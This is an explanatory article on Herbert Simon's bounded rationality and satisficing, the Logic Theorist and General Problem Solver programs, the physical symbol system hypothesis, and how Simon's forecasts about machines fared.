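# Herbert Simon's early AI programs and bounded rationality

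## Bounded rationality and satisficing before AI

Herbert Simon (1916–2001) was an American political scientist who moved into economics, psychology and computing. He won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for his research on decision-making in organisations. He used the term *bounded rationality* to describe choices that are as reasonable as the chooser's limited knowledge, time and computing power allow. He developed the idea to explain how managers and firms behave, and later wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw, two researchers at the RAND Corporation in California.

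### The playgrounds of Milwaukee

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon traced the theory to a puzzle he met in Milwaukee, his home town. In 1934–35, still in his teens, he studied how the city ran its public recreation facilities, which the school board and the public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the recreation programme's purpose, and neither seemed to be trying to take over the other's responsibilities. Yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide money between upkeep of the grounds and play supervision.

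According to Simon's economics textbooks, managers should settle such quarrels by moving money from upkeep to supervision as long as the last dollar does more good in supervision. They should stop when it does equal good in both, because no further transfer would help. The question was why the managers did not do this.

Simon concluded that the managers couldn't balance spending at the margin. Doing so takes a production function, a schedule of how much benefit each extra dollar of upkeep or supervision yields, and nobody had one or could measure one. The managers had only rough notions instead, and these conflicted. The public works administrator saw a playground as a physical thing, a patch of green in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a social one, where children played together with adult guidance. Each judged the budget by their own office's subordinate goal.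 Simon and a colleague later found the same habit among business executives who read a case study of a company in trouble. The sales and accounting executives identified a sales problem, while those in manufacturing identified a problem of internal organisation.

### What the classical chooser must know

The managers failed to follow the economic theory of choice, which assumes a perfectly rational agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry describes this agent as having complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve the optimisation problem of finding the best one. The agent also needs a complete and consistent ordering of the outcomes, which means it can rank any two outcomes, however different, or judge them equal, and its rankings never run in a circle.

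In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon put these requirements into symbols to see which of them a real chooser could do without. A is the set of all available actions, and S is the set of possible outcomes. Each action a leads to one of a set of outcomes, Sₐ, which may have one member or many. A payoff function V(s) gives the value of each outcome s. A classical chooser who knows the probability Pₐ(s) of each outcome takes the action with the highest expected payoff, which is the sum of V(s) × Pₐ(s) over all the outcomes in Sₐ. A chooser who does not know the probabilities can take the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Either way, the chooser has to value every outcome of every action before choosing.

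Simon held that there was no evidence that people do, or can do, these computations in situations of any complexity, but he offered little evidence for his own alternative. He called his method "casual empiricism", meaning common experience and introspection, and left it to others to find out how often people use the shortcuts he described.

Some economists thought the limits of human rationality didn't matter to their theories. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that unrealistic assumptions do a theory no harm if its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose in hand. On this view, people need not calculate the best choice, as long as they choose as if they had. Simon replied in his Nobel lecture that the predictions usually cited do not require people to maximise. For instance, Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the classical theory, had shown in 1962 that demand curves would slope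 downward under many other decision rules, because a rise in price shrinks what people can afford however they choose. This result weakens an argument for the classical theory, but it isn't evidence for Simon's. Friedman's defence doesn't help anyone who wants to build a machine that makes choices, though, because a program has to specify how the machine chooses.

### The 1955 model

Simon's first simplification was to shrink the set of actions, A. People choose only from the actions they happen to consider, a smaller set that later writers denote Å. His second was to reduce the payoff, V(s), from a fine scale to two values: 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not.

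Simon gave the example of a man selling a house who considers any offer of $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. This two-step scale treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equal, although the seller would rather have $25,000. Simon defended it on two grounds. Offers often come one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so he never has to choose between $16,000 and $25,000. The scale is also a fair approximation of the seller's true preferences when extra money soon stops mattering much to him.

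With a payoff of this kind, the chooser can start by finding a set of outcomes, S', that are all satisfactory, and then look for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in S'. Such an action guarantees a satisfactory result, and the chooser does not need to assign any probabilities to find it. The chooser may begin with only a vague idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, but needs to work out only which ones lead to S'. Once the search succeeds, further information cannot improve the choice, because no outcome scores higher than 1.

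Simon compared this with linear programming, the mathematics of planning under limits expressed as linear inequalities. A wartime production plan is feasible if it stays within the available labour and steel, and optimal if it is the best of the feasible plans. If the planner adds another inequality, requiring the payoff to exceed a given amount, any plan that satisfies all the inequalities is good enough, and the planner can stop looking for a better one. This approach depends on setting the required amount sensibly.

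The same device works for goods that have no common measure. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may not know how much prestige a warm winter is worth. In Simon's version, each component of the payoff has its own minimum, kᵢ, and an outcome is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every component i. The two managers in Milwaukee could have used such a rule. They had no way to trade upkeep against supervision, but they might well have agreed on a minimum standard for the grounds and a minimum number of supervised hours.

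### When to stop, and what to do when nothing turns up

So far the procedure may yield several satisfactory actions or none. When there are several, Simon supposed that people examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who sees a forced mate, for example, plays it without looking for another. This is *satisficing*, which means searching until an option meets a set standard, then taking it without looking for the best. The standard is called the *aspiration level*, a term Simon took from psychology. *Satisficing*, a review of sixty years of research by Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), traces the term to German work of 1931 by Tamara Dembo and to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who translated it into English. Simon introduced the verb "satisfice" a year after the model, and *Simon's bounded rationality* by Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) dates the phrase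 "bounded rationality" to a book he published in 1957.

Simon allowed the standard to change when no option meets it. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, until an option that had looked inadequate becomes acceptable. If the house seller holds out for $15,000 but gets only offers of about $13,000 for two months, he will probably lower his price. In an appendix, Simon worked out the best price to hold out for when the seller knows the probabilities of all future offers. He then remarked that a seller who lacks those probabilities will set a high price and adjust it based on the offers he gets. Simon called this "a more bumbling kind of rationality" and thought it was the kind that people can manage.

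A satisficer whose standard falls over time may accept an option worse than one already rejected, which cannot happen with a fixed standard. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later preferred to describe the satisficer's choice as the best so far rather than as good enough. With a fixed standard, the first option that is good enough is also the best so far, because every earlier option fell short. But a seller who refuses $14,500 in March, then loses heart and accepts $14,000 in June, has taken less than the best offer so far.

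The chooser can also change the set of options he considers, which Simon called Å. The seller might keep his price and advertise in the next town, or think of letting the house instead. Å widens when search is hard and narrows when it is easy, and the more persistent the chooser, the more he adjusts Å rather than his aspiration level. Simon had a little evidence for this from a puzzle he had given students and friends about running a hot-dog stand, in which one option promised a large profit or ruin depending on an event whose probability they could not compute. They were very reluctant to stay within the options on offer, and tried to invent safer ones.

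### Chess, search trees and heuristics

The only numbers Simon gives come from a chess example in which White is about to make the twentieth move of a game. S is the set of positions that might arise by the thirtieth move, and S' contains those that White can recognise as clearly won. White picks a move that seems to lead to S' and considers Black's possible replies. Some lead to positions that White had not thought of but now sees are winning, and these are added to S'. If Black has a reply that keeps the game out of S', White drops the move and tries another, looking for a good move rather than the best one.

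The possible continuations form a *search tree*. The present position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position, from which the replies branch again. Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, would give about 10²⁴ legal variations, or roughly 32 options per move. The number of lines grows exponentially, multiplying by 32 with each move. There are about a thousand lines two moves ahead and a million four moves ahead. A machine examining a million lines a second would need about 30 billion years to cover all sixteen moves. Simon tried his own procedure on two middle-game positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each.

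Two positions that Simon picked and analysed himself are thin evidence, and they probably favoured his theory. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a RAND draft of the same paper, describes them as "chess combinations", which are forcing sequences in which checks and captures leave the opponent few sensible replies. Simon conceded that the saving depends on facts about the game, above all on whether a player can recognise a good share of the winning positions as winning.

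Satisficing accounts for only part of the saving. A player content with any win needs only one good move at each of White's eight turns, but must still have an answer to every reply by Black. If White guesses right every time, that leaves 32⁸ lines, or about a trillion, which is a tiny fraction of 10²⁴ but still ten billion times more than 100. To get down to 100 lines, White must consider fewer than two replies, on average, at each of Black's turns. That requires either a position in which Black has hardly any replies or enough knowledge of chess to see which replies matter and which positions need no further analysis.

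Heuristics provide that second kind of saving. When Newell, Shaw and Simon described their first program, the Logic Theorist, in 1957, they used the word *algorithm* only for a procedure guaranteed to find a solution if one exists, however much work it takes. (Today the word covers any exact step-by-step procedure.) Searching all 10²⁴ variations for a forced win within sixteen moves is an algorithm in their sense. A *heuristic* is a procedure that may solve the problem, often with little work, but is not guaranteed to. "Consider only checks and captures" is a heuristic. It finds many wins quickly but misses any that begin with a quiet move.

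Later writers often conflate satisficing with heuristics. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003), psychologists who study simple decision rules, write of "satisficing heuristics for sequential search", and a heuristic can include a stopping point. But satisficing is a rule for when to stop searching, whereas a heuristic guides where to search, and people can use either without the other. A house seller who accepts the first good enough offer satisfices without a heuristic, since the seller doesn't control the order in which buyers arrive. A dispatcher planning a delivery round may use the heuristic of starting with routes that link neighbouring stops, but not satisfice, because they keep comparing routes in the hope of finding a shorter one.

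Chess and the Milwaukee playground budget also differ in why nobody can find the best choice. Artinger and colleagues call a problem intractable when the options and consequences are all fixed in advance but are too many for any mind or machine to find the best, as in chess. They call it uncertainty when nobody can list the possible outcomes beforehand. The playground budget was closer to uncertainty. A faster calculator would not have helped the managers, because they had no figures to enter. Artinger and colleagues conclude from their review that satisficing can do better than more elaborate methods in both kinds of case, but usually does worse when the options and probabilities are known and the calculations are manageable.

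Simon's 1955 paper gives a fairly complete account of when to stop searching, but very little on where to look. He admitted that when a chess position contains two forced mates, "we have no theory that predicts the order" in which a player will find them. In his conclusion, he wrote that if a person and a computer took the same intelligence test, each would score as a genius on the parts where the other looked like a moron. He suggested that comparing different definitions of rational choice could help people design and use computers that did reasonably well on the parts where machines were weak. He had already made this remark in the 1953 draft, before he had written any programs.

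## How the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver searched

A search program needs a rule for where to look next as well as one for when to stop. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon designed at the end of 1955 and wrote with Shaw, searched for proofs in elementary logic. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) recounts that the group had considered chess and then geometry, and turned to logic because it needs no diagrams. Simon first tested the program by having his wife, his children and some graduate students act out its parts. The program produced its first proof on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC, in August 1956.

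### Five axioms and the British Museum

The theorems came from chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. The chapter deals with statements, p, q and r, joined by "or", "not" and "implies", where "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q". It rests on five axioms:

- (p or p) implies p
- q implies (p or q)
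- (p or q) implies (q or p)
- [p or (q or r)] implies [q or (p or r)]
- (q implies r) implies [(p or q) implies (p or r)]

A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem or a consequence of the lines above it. One can derive a consequence by replacing a variable throughout with any expression, by replacing "implies" with its definition, or by *detachment*, which means deriving B from A and "A implies B". Like the rules of chess, these rules determine which steps are legal but not which legal step to take.

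A program can search without guidance by trying every permitted step. Newell, Shaw and Simon described this procedure in 1957 and named it after the British Museum, because it seemed to them about as sensible as setting monkeys to type out the museum's books. It starts with the axioms, makes every permitted substitution, replacement and detachment, adds the results to the statements it can use, and repeats. It compares each new statement with the theorem to be proved. The procedure eventually produces any provable theorem, so it is an algorithm in their sense. They estimated that its first thousand theorems would include only six of the sixty-odd in the chapter. Proving the whole chapter would take hundreds of thousands of years, partly because the machine would have to compare each new statement with all the old ones to remove duplicates.

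### Working backward from the theorem

The Logic Theorist started from the theorem it had to prove and looked for known results that could lead there. It had four methods.

| Method | To prove | Find a known theorem | What remains to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | X | that turns into X when its variables and connectives change | nothing |
| Detachment | B | A implies B | A |
| Forward chaining | a implies c | a implies b | b implies c |
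| Backward chaining | a implies c | b implies c | a implies b |

*Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) traces the Logic Theorist's proof of "p implies p", theorem 2.08 in *Principia*. Substitution fails because no stored theorem is similar enough. Detachment finds a theorem that can become "p implies (p implies p)", which leaves the program to prove p. It can't, since p may be false. Forward chaining then finds the earlier theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves "(p or p) implies p" to prove. This is the first axiom, so the proof is complete.

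Theorem 2.45, "not-(p or q) implies not-p", needs detachment, so the program has to find a stored theorem whose right-hand side can become 2.45. Theorem 2.16, "(A implies B) implies (not-B implies not-A)", works if A is p and B is "p or q". Its left-hand side, now "p implies (p or q)", becomes the new problem, which the program solves directly by substitution in theorem 2.2, "A implies (A or B)". The proof is only a few lines long, but the JOHNNIAC took 12 minutes to find it, presumably because most of the subproblems it tried led nowhere.

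Newell, Shaw and Simon used two safes to explain the advantage of working backward. Each safe has ten dials with ten settings each, which makes ten billion combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly needs five billion trials on average. The second safe is faulty, and each dial clicks at the right setting. The burglar can set its dials one at a time, at about five trials each, and open the safe in about 50.

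The program gets its equivalent of the safe's clicks from *matching*, a routine that compares two expressions piece by piece and tries to make them identical. To get "r implies (r or r)" from "p implies (q or p)", the routine compares the first variable in each and finds that p must become r, whatever the rest of the expression looks like. A click guarantees that a dial is right, but a good match can still leave an impossible subproblem, as it did with p.

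Matching is slow, so the program first ran a faster *similarity test*. It described each expression by counting its levels, its distinct variables and the places those variables occupy, and tried to match only theorems whose description agreed with the problem's. According to Newell and colleagues, about one theorem in ten passed. The test is a heuristic because it can reject a theorem that would have worked. For instance, substituting a long expression for p in a short axiom changes all three counts.

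An executive routine tried substitution on a problem, then detachment, then the two kinds of chaining. Whenever detachment or chaining produced a subproblem, the program tried to prove it by substitution and, if that failed, added it to a list. After finishing with a problem, the program took the next one from the list. It stopped when it found a proof, reached its time limit, filled its memory or ran out of untried subproblems.

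### What the program proved

In the 1957 experiment, Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the program the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order. It proved 38 of them, 17 by substitution alone. Newell and colleagues report that about half the proofs took less than a minute each, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes. The time rose sharply with each extra step in the proof.

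Most of the 14 failures came when the program ran out of time or memory. It stopped after 23 minutes without proving theorem 2.31, "[p or (q or r)] implies [(p or q) or r]", which only moves a pair of brackets. Its methods could not prove theorem 2.13, "p or not-not-not-p", however long it ran. A person can start from "p or not-p" and replace "not-p" with "not-not-not-p", which it implies. The program could chain only through implications and could not make this replacement inside an "or".

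Moews and Shrager have since tested the design again. Moews ran the version that Newell and Simon published in 1956, which had existed only on paper, and it proved 40 of the 52 theorems. Stefferud (1963) rewrote the program for teaching in *The Logic Theory Machine*, and that version gave 33 correct proofs and two doubtful ones. These runs make the 1957 figure believable but don't reproduce it, because the 1957 program came between the two versions and Moews had to repair both. For example, the substitution routine in the 1956 listing could replace a variable with an expression containing that same variable, and so loop forever.

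The number of proofs also depends on how much work the program is allowed to do. In Shrager's earlier *Executable Archaeology* (2026), the teaching version proved 16 of 23 theorems with a limit of 20,000 machine cycles per theorem. Moews raised the limit to 200,000, and the program proved two theorems that Shrager's run had missed, 2.14 and 2.21. The two runs also used different interpreters and lists of theorems, so the higher limit may not fully explain the difference.

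The program's best-known proof is of theorem 2.85, which is outside the set of 52 that ends at 2.64. Moews and Shrager report that the proof was shorter and more direct than the one in *Principia*, and that Russell "responded with delight" when Simon showed it to him. A January 1958 working paper on the proof lists "L. T." as first author.

### The cost of thinking

Newell, Shaw and Simon counted the operations that each part of the search used, so they could see when a heuristic took more computation than it saved. The similarity test saved effort on theorem 2.08 but wasted it on 2.45, because the program recomputed the descriptions of the stored theorems each time it needed them. The remedy was to compute the descriptions once at the start, which they reported took about 20 seconds and saved about a third of the later computing time.

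Stored theorems could also help or hurt the search. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. It failed with the axioms alone and took 15 minutes with the axioms and theorem 2.03. But for theorem 2.48, a shorter list of theorems cut the work from 51,450 operations to 18,558, because the program had fewer dead ends to explore. Newell and colleagues describe a version of this experiment in which the time fell from 45 minutes to 15 when the program had only the axioms and theorem 2.16.

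This is an example of bounded rationality, which the 1955 paper could only describe. Knowledge takes time to use, so a chooser with more of it may do worse. But the experimenters picked theorem 2.16 themselves. The Logic Theorist had only the similarity test to judge which of its theorems were worth consulting for a given problem.

### Wang's objection

In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), the logician Hao Wang argued that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made an easy task look hard. In the summer of 1958, Wang wrote a program for an IBM 704 that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute excluding reading and printing. It proved theorem 2.45 in about 3 seconds and 2.31 in about 6. The 704 was faster than the JOHNNIAC, but not nearly fast enough to explain the difference.

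Wang's program did no guessing. It wrote a theorem as two lists on either side of an arrow, meaning that if everything on the left is true, then something on the right is true. It then removed the connectives one at a time by fixed rules. For 2.45 the lines are:

1. not-(p or q) → not-p
2. → not-p, (p or q)
3. p → (p or q)
4. p → p, q

Moving a negated statement across the arrow removes its "not", and an "or" on the right becomes a comma. The last line has p on both sides, so the theorem holds. Some rules split a line into two, both of which must pass. Since every step removes a connective, the procedure always ends in either a proof or a counterexample.

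Newell, Shaw and Simon set aside mechanical tests such as truth tables, which check a statement for every combination of true and false, because such tests do not yield a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Wang wrote that the three had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". He couldn't see why his own program's proofs were any less acceptable, and thought it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with an especially inefficient algorithm.

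In a 2011 mailing-list exchange, *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, the logician Martin Davis pointed out that the Logic Theorist, unlike Wang's program, gave proofs from the axioms in the style of *Principia*. That is a harder task, so the two programs' times are not strictly comparable.

The more important reply is that the group wanted to study how people solve problems when they have no method that is sure to work. A quick algorithm for logic is no more an objection to that than a pocket calculator is to a study of mental arithmetic. This reply defends the Logic Theorist as psychology, but it means giving up two claims in the 1958 paper. Newell and colleagues wrote that they had built the program firmly believing that only one using many human processes would be practicable. They also treated its success as strong evidence that people think in a similar way, arguing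 that the only fully specified alternatives were brute-force searches. Wang's program was practicable, used no brute force and worked in a way that few people would think of.

Wang suggested keeping heuristics for problems with no efficient general algorithm, such as those of number theory. An algorithm could efficiently prove theorems of elementary logic of this size, but most of the decisions that interested Simon have no such algorithm.

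### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods were useless outside logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon next tried to separate problem-solving from subject matter in a program called the General Problem Solver (GPS). Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* is dated December 1958. Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, credits GPS in his memorial *Allen Newell* with setting the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

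Its main technique was *means-ends analysis*, which means finding a difference between the present situation and the goal, then choosing an action that reduces it. GPS did this with three types of goal, each of which could set up the others:

- *Transform* object a into object b. GPS compares the two. If they differ, it sets a goal of reducing the difference, then tries to transform the result into b.
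- *Reduce* difference d. GPS looks up d in a table that links differences to operators, the actions available, and sets a goal of applying one that is relevant.
- *Apply* operator q to object a. If a has the form that q requires, GPS carries out the operation. If not, it sets a goal of reducing that difference first.

Take the equation 7x + 5 = 3x + 17, where the goal is an expression of the form "x = a number". The search could go like this:

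| Difference from the goal | Operator in the table | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is an x term on the right | Subtract it from both sides | 4x + 5 = 17 |
| There is a number on the left | Subtract it from both sides | 4x = 12 |
| x has a multiplier | Divide both sides by it | x = 3 |

If GPS had tried to remove the multiplier first, and the division operator required an x term alone on the left, the 5 would have prevented GPS from applying that operator. The apply goal would then have set a subgoal of removing the 5. GPS could therefore plan to use an operator before the conditions for applying it were met.

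The programmer had to write the table, which contains nearly all the algebra in this example. The University of Texas at Austin course page *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes GPS as able to work in a new area once it has knowledge specific to that area. The programmer had to supply a way of representing the objects, the operators and their conditions, the differences to look for, and the links between differences and operators. The programmer also had to specify which differences were harder to remove, so that GPS would deal with those first.

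*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces part of a trace from Newell and Simon's 1972 book *Human Problem Solving*. In the trace, GPS turns "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R" by swapping the two halves, rewriting "not-P implies Q" as "P or Q", and then swapping P and Q. It also drops a subgoal because the difference to be removed is no easier than the one it started with. This rule prevents much fruitless searching, but it also rules out any solution that must first move further from the goal.

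In a 1969 book, George Ernst and Newell tested how general GPS was on eleven kinds of task, including the Tower of Hanoi, the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle, symbolic integration and parsing sentences. GPS could handle simple examples from this range, but someone had to recast every task in its terms beforehand, and the greater generality did not make it better at hard problems. According to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997), Newell spent much of his later career working on the limitations and inflexibility of these early programs.

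Newell and Simon also meant GPS as a theory of how people think. They gave students logic problems like the one above, asked them to think aloud, and compared the transcripts with the program's trace. Newell and colleagues had already defended this method, arguing that talking while working is behaviour like any other, unlike a person's theories about their own thinking. In a comparison published in 1961, a student's remarks followed the program's goals fairly closely for long stretches. The student also did things that GPS could not, such as dealing with both halves of an expression at once and going back to correct an earlier step.

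Moews and Shrager note that the group had added means-ends analysis to its programs after studying people proving theorems, so some of the agreement was built in. A close fit to a few transcripts from one kind of puzzle is also weak evidence of how people choose a job or divide a budget.

### How far the programs satisficed

Holme and Tsvetkova (2025) observe in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* that Simon's ideas can often be traced to his work on decisions in organisations. The Logic Theorist uses his 1955 stopping rule. A valid proof scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and the program takes the first proof it finds without looking for a shorter one. Nothing in the program selected for short proofs, so the elegance of its proof of theorem 2.85 was a by-product. The program also gives up when its resources run out. The JOHNNIAC, the computer it ran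 on, had 4,096 words of fast memory and carried out about 15,000 operations a second.

The Logic Theorist lacked the rest of the 1955 model. It had no aspiration level that fell when the search went badly, partly because of the task. A house seller can settle for $13,000, but half a proof is no use. A program that graded proofs by length could have looked for a short one first and then settled for a long one, but the Logic Theorist did not grade them. It also did not widen its search in response to difficulty, as Simon's persistent chooser does. It took subproblems in a fixed order, and its list of them grew by the same rules whether or not it was making progress. Newell and colleagues mention that the program may take simple subproblems first, but that ordering rule was also written in advance. The experimenters set the time limit, and the program never calculated whether it was worth searching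 for another minute.

Like the Logic Theorist, GPS accepts the first sequence of operators that reaches the goal, and its goal does not change. Its advance was in choosing where to search, which Newell and Simon (1976) later made central to a general hypothesis about intelligence. The group came closer to the 1955 model in its work on chess, where moves can be better or worse. In a 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon proposed that their chess program play the first move that reached an acceptance level.

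## The symbol system hypothesis and Simon's forecasts about machines and jobs

Newell and Simon had been building such programs for twenty years by 1976, when *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* proposed a general law about what makes intelligence possible. The paper was their lecture for the 1975 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

### The hypothesis and its evidence

A *physical symbol system* is a physical machine that stores, builds and changes symbol structures, which can stand for objects and processes. The symbols are physical patterns, such as ink marks or charges in a memory chip. A symbol structure, or expression, is a group of symbols in some physical relation, such as side by side. Newell and Simon used two terms to connect expressions with the world:

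- An expression *designates* an object if the system, given the expression, can affect the object or behave in a way that depends on it. A file name designates a file because a computer can use the name to open or delete it.
- A system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out. A computer interprets a program by running it.

The system must also be able to create and change any expression, keep expressions until it deletes them, and hold practically any number of them. An ordinary computer with enough memory qualifies.

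The hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". *Necessary* means that any system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and *sufficient* means that any large enough physical symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. By general intelligence, Newell and Simon meant the human range of behaviour, which suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings "within some limits of speed and complexity". A single intelligent system that was not a symbol system would refute the claim of necessity. The claim of sufficiency is harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed program was too small or badly organised.

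Newell and Simon's evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence was the growing list of programs that did something clever, starting with the Logic Theorist. In ten or fifteen years, chess programs had gone from playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. The evidence that symbol systems are necessary came from psychology, where symbol-processing models had become the leading explanations of problem solving and long-term memory. Newell and Simon also pointed to the lack of rival theories, since neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. They presented the hypothesis as an empirical generalisation that "could indeed be false".

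The lack of rivals was weak evidence. Newell, Shaw and Simon had relied on a similar argument in 1958, and Wang's program had already shown them wrong. The psychological evidence was also lopsided, because people solving logic puzzles are unusually likely to work step by step with symbols, and recognising a face may be quite different.

### Is a symbol system enough?

The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a closed room and answering questions in Chinese by following an English rulebook for matching characters by their shapes. His answers might be perfect even though he knew no Chinese.

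Searle grants that the program behaves intelligently, so his Chinese room argument does not challenge the 1976 hypothesis, which is about action. It does challenge Simon's further claim that such machines think. Simon saw no difference between behaving intelligently and thinking. Creative Computing (1983) reported that he would find out whether a person was thinking by setting a problem, and saw no reason to test a computer differently. A defender can also say that the symbols in the room designate nothing, whereas a robot that fetches the right cup on request has connected the word to the cup. Searle answered that a robot's cameras would only pass more meaningless symbols into the room. Better programs will not settle this dispute, because Searle already assumed that they perform perfectly.

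Hubert Dreyfus, also a philosopher, made an objection that experience could test. In a 1965 RAND report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and in later books, Dreyfus argued that skilled people see what matters in a situation rather than applying rules, and that nobody can write this ability down as instructions. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) judged the 1965 criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser also noted that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a digital computer programmed by the methods of the time.

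That loose wording now matters a great deal. As Dreyfus expected, programs built from hand-written rules never came close to general intelligence. But digital computers acquired much of the skill he thought beyond them once researchers stopped writing the rules and trained the machines on examples.

### Is a symbol system needed?

The trained machines are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody gives it a symbol for "dog" or a rule for using one. If it is intelligent without being a symbol system, then the hypothesis is wrong that intelligence requires one.

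One defence of the hypothesis is that anything running on a computer is a symbol system. Simon came close to this view in the 1990s, when he and Alonso Vera counted even a neural network that steered a vehicle as symbolic. The network's builder, Dean Pomerleau, and David Touretzky objected in 1994 that if every signal is a symbol, sufficiency follows almost automatically from the fact that computers can simulate other machines. The 1976 lecture supports their objection, because Newell and Simon wrote there that their hypothesis went "far beyond" that general point about computers and made a specific claim about how intelligent machines are built.

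A better defence is to look for symbols that the network has formed in training. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues studied how language models continue patterns such as "the third word repeats the first" when the words themselves are arbitrary. They found that early parts of the network turned the words into something like variables, middle parts used those variables to continue the pattern, and later parts looked up the word that belonged to the predicted variable. The network had learned, without being programmed to do so, a process close to what Newell and Simon had in mind. The tasks were narrow, though, and a network may do most of its work in another way.

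A language model working as an agent also uses symbols outside its network. It writes notes and reads them back, names files and changes them, and writes programs and runs them. This text designates things and can be interpreted in exactly the 1976 sense. So the claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system is still reasonable for the whole agent. It looks wrong for the inside of the network, where learned numbers do the job that hand-written heuristics did in the Logic Theorist.

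### Four forecasts for 1967

Simon had made bolder claims long before the hypothesis, in a 1957 talk to the Operations Research Society of America. He wrote the talk with Newell, and the society's journal printed it early in 1958. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes it at length. Simon said that operations research had succeeded with well-structured problems, which have numbers, a clear goal and a known method, but that most important executive decisions were not well structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is searching for words. Simon thought that heuristic programs would soon handle such problems too, although he warned that working examples were "still very few". He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

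Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion by 1967, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, using far more brute-force search than Simon had expected.

*A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem.* When this forecast came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians outside that area had worked on it. The results of 2026 clearly qualify. In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that any method for solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT must take exponential time, as Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Many researchers had built on the hypothesis, so the system had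 to discover that it was false as well as prove it. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that one of its models had found the core of another refutation with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.

*A computer will write music that critics value.* When Simon spoke, the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in the style of Palestrina, and a "competent judge" had told him the result was interesting. In the 1990s, David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence wrote pieces that some listeners took for Bach. Critics never agreed on when the forecast came true, but the 1990s are a fair guess.

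*Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs.* Gigerenzer and Goldstein give a fuller version of this forecast, which also allows "qualitative statements" about programs. Most theories were not programs by 1967, and most still are not. Programs became a normal way to state theories of memory and problem solving, but much of psychology, including most work on personality and social behaviour, does not use them. The allowance for qualitative statements makes the forecast hard to judge, because with enough effort one can restate almost any theory of the mind as a statement about programs.

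Simon judged his own forecasts leniently. Langlois (2002) reports in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* that Simon said in a 1994 interview that all of them except the chess forecast had come true.

### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's most famous forecast was that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. The web list *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* dates it to 1965, and other lists give 1956 or 1960. The forecast comes from Simon's fifty-page book *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), so the twenty years ended in 1980. Muehlhauser traces the sentence to 1960 and quotes the passage around it. The 1965 date probably comes from *The Shape of Automation* (1965), since the New York Public Library catalogue shows that the third part of that book has the same title as the 1960 book.

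In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep an advantage in rough manual work, in operating machinery such as earth-movers, in some problem solving and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser takes this as a sign that Simon may not have been predicting machines with general human ability. That reading seems too generous, because Simon was describing a relative advantage, which people can have even if machines are better at everything, and he said plainly that the twenty-year forecast was about what was technically possible. He made the same claim in another 1960 essay, which Langlois quotes, predicting that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than twenty-five years".

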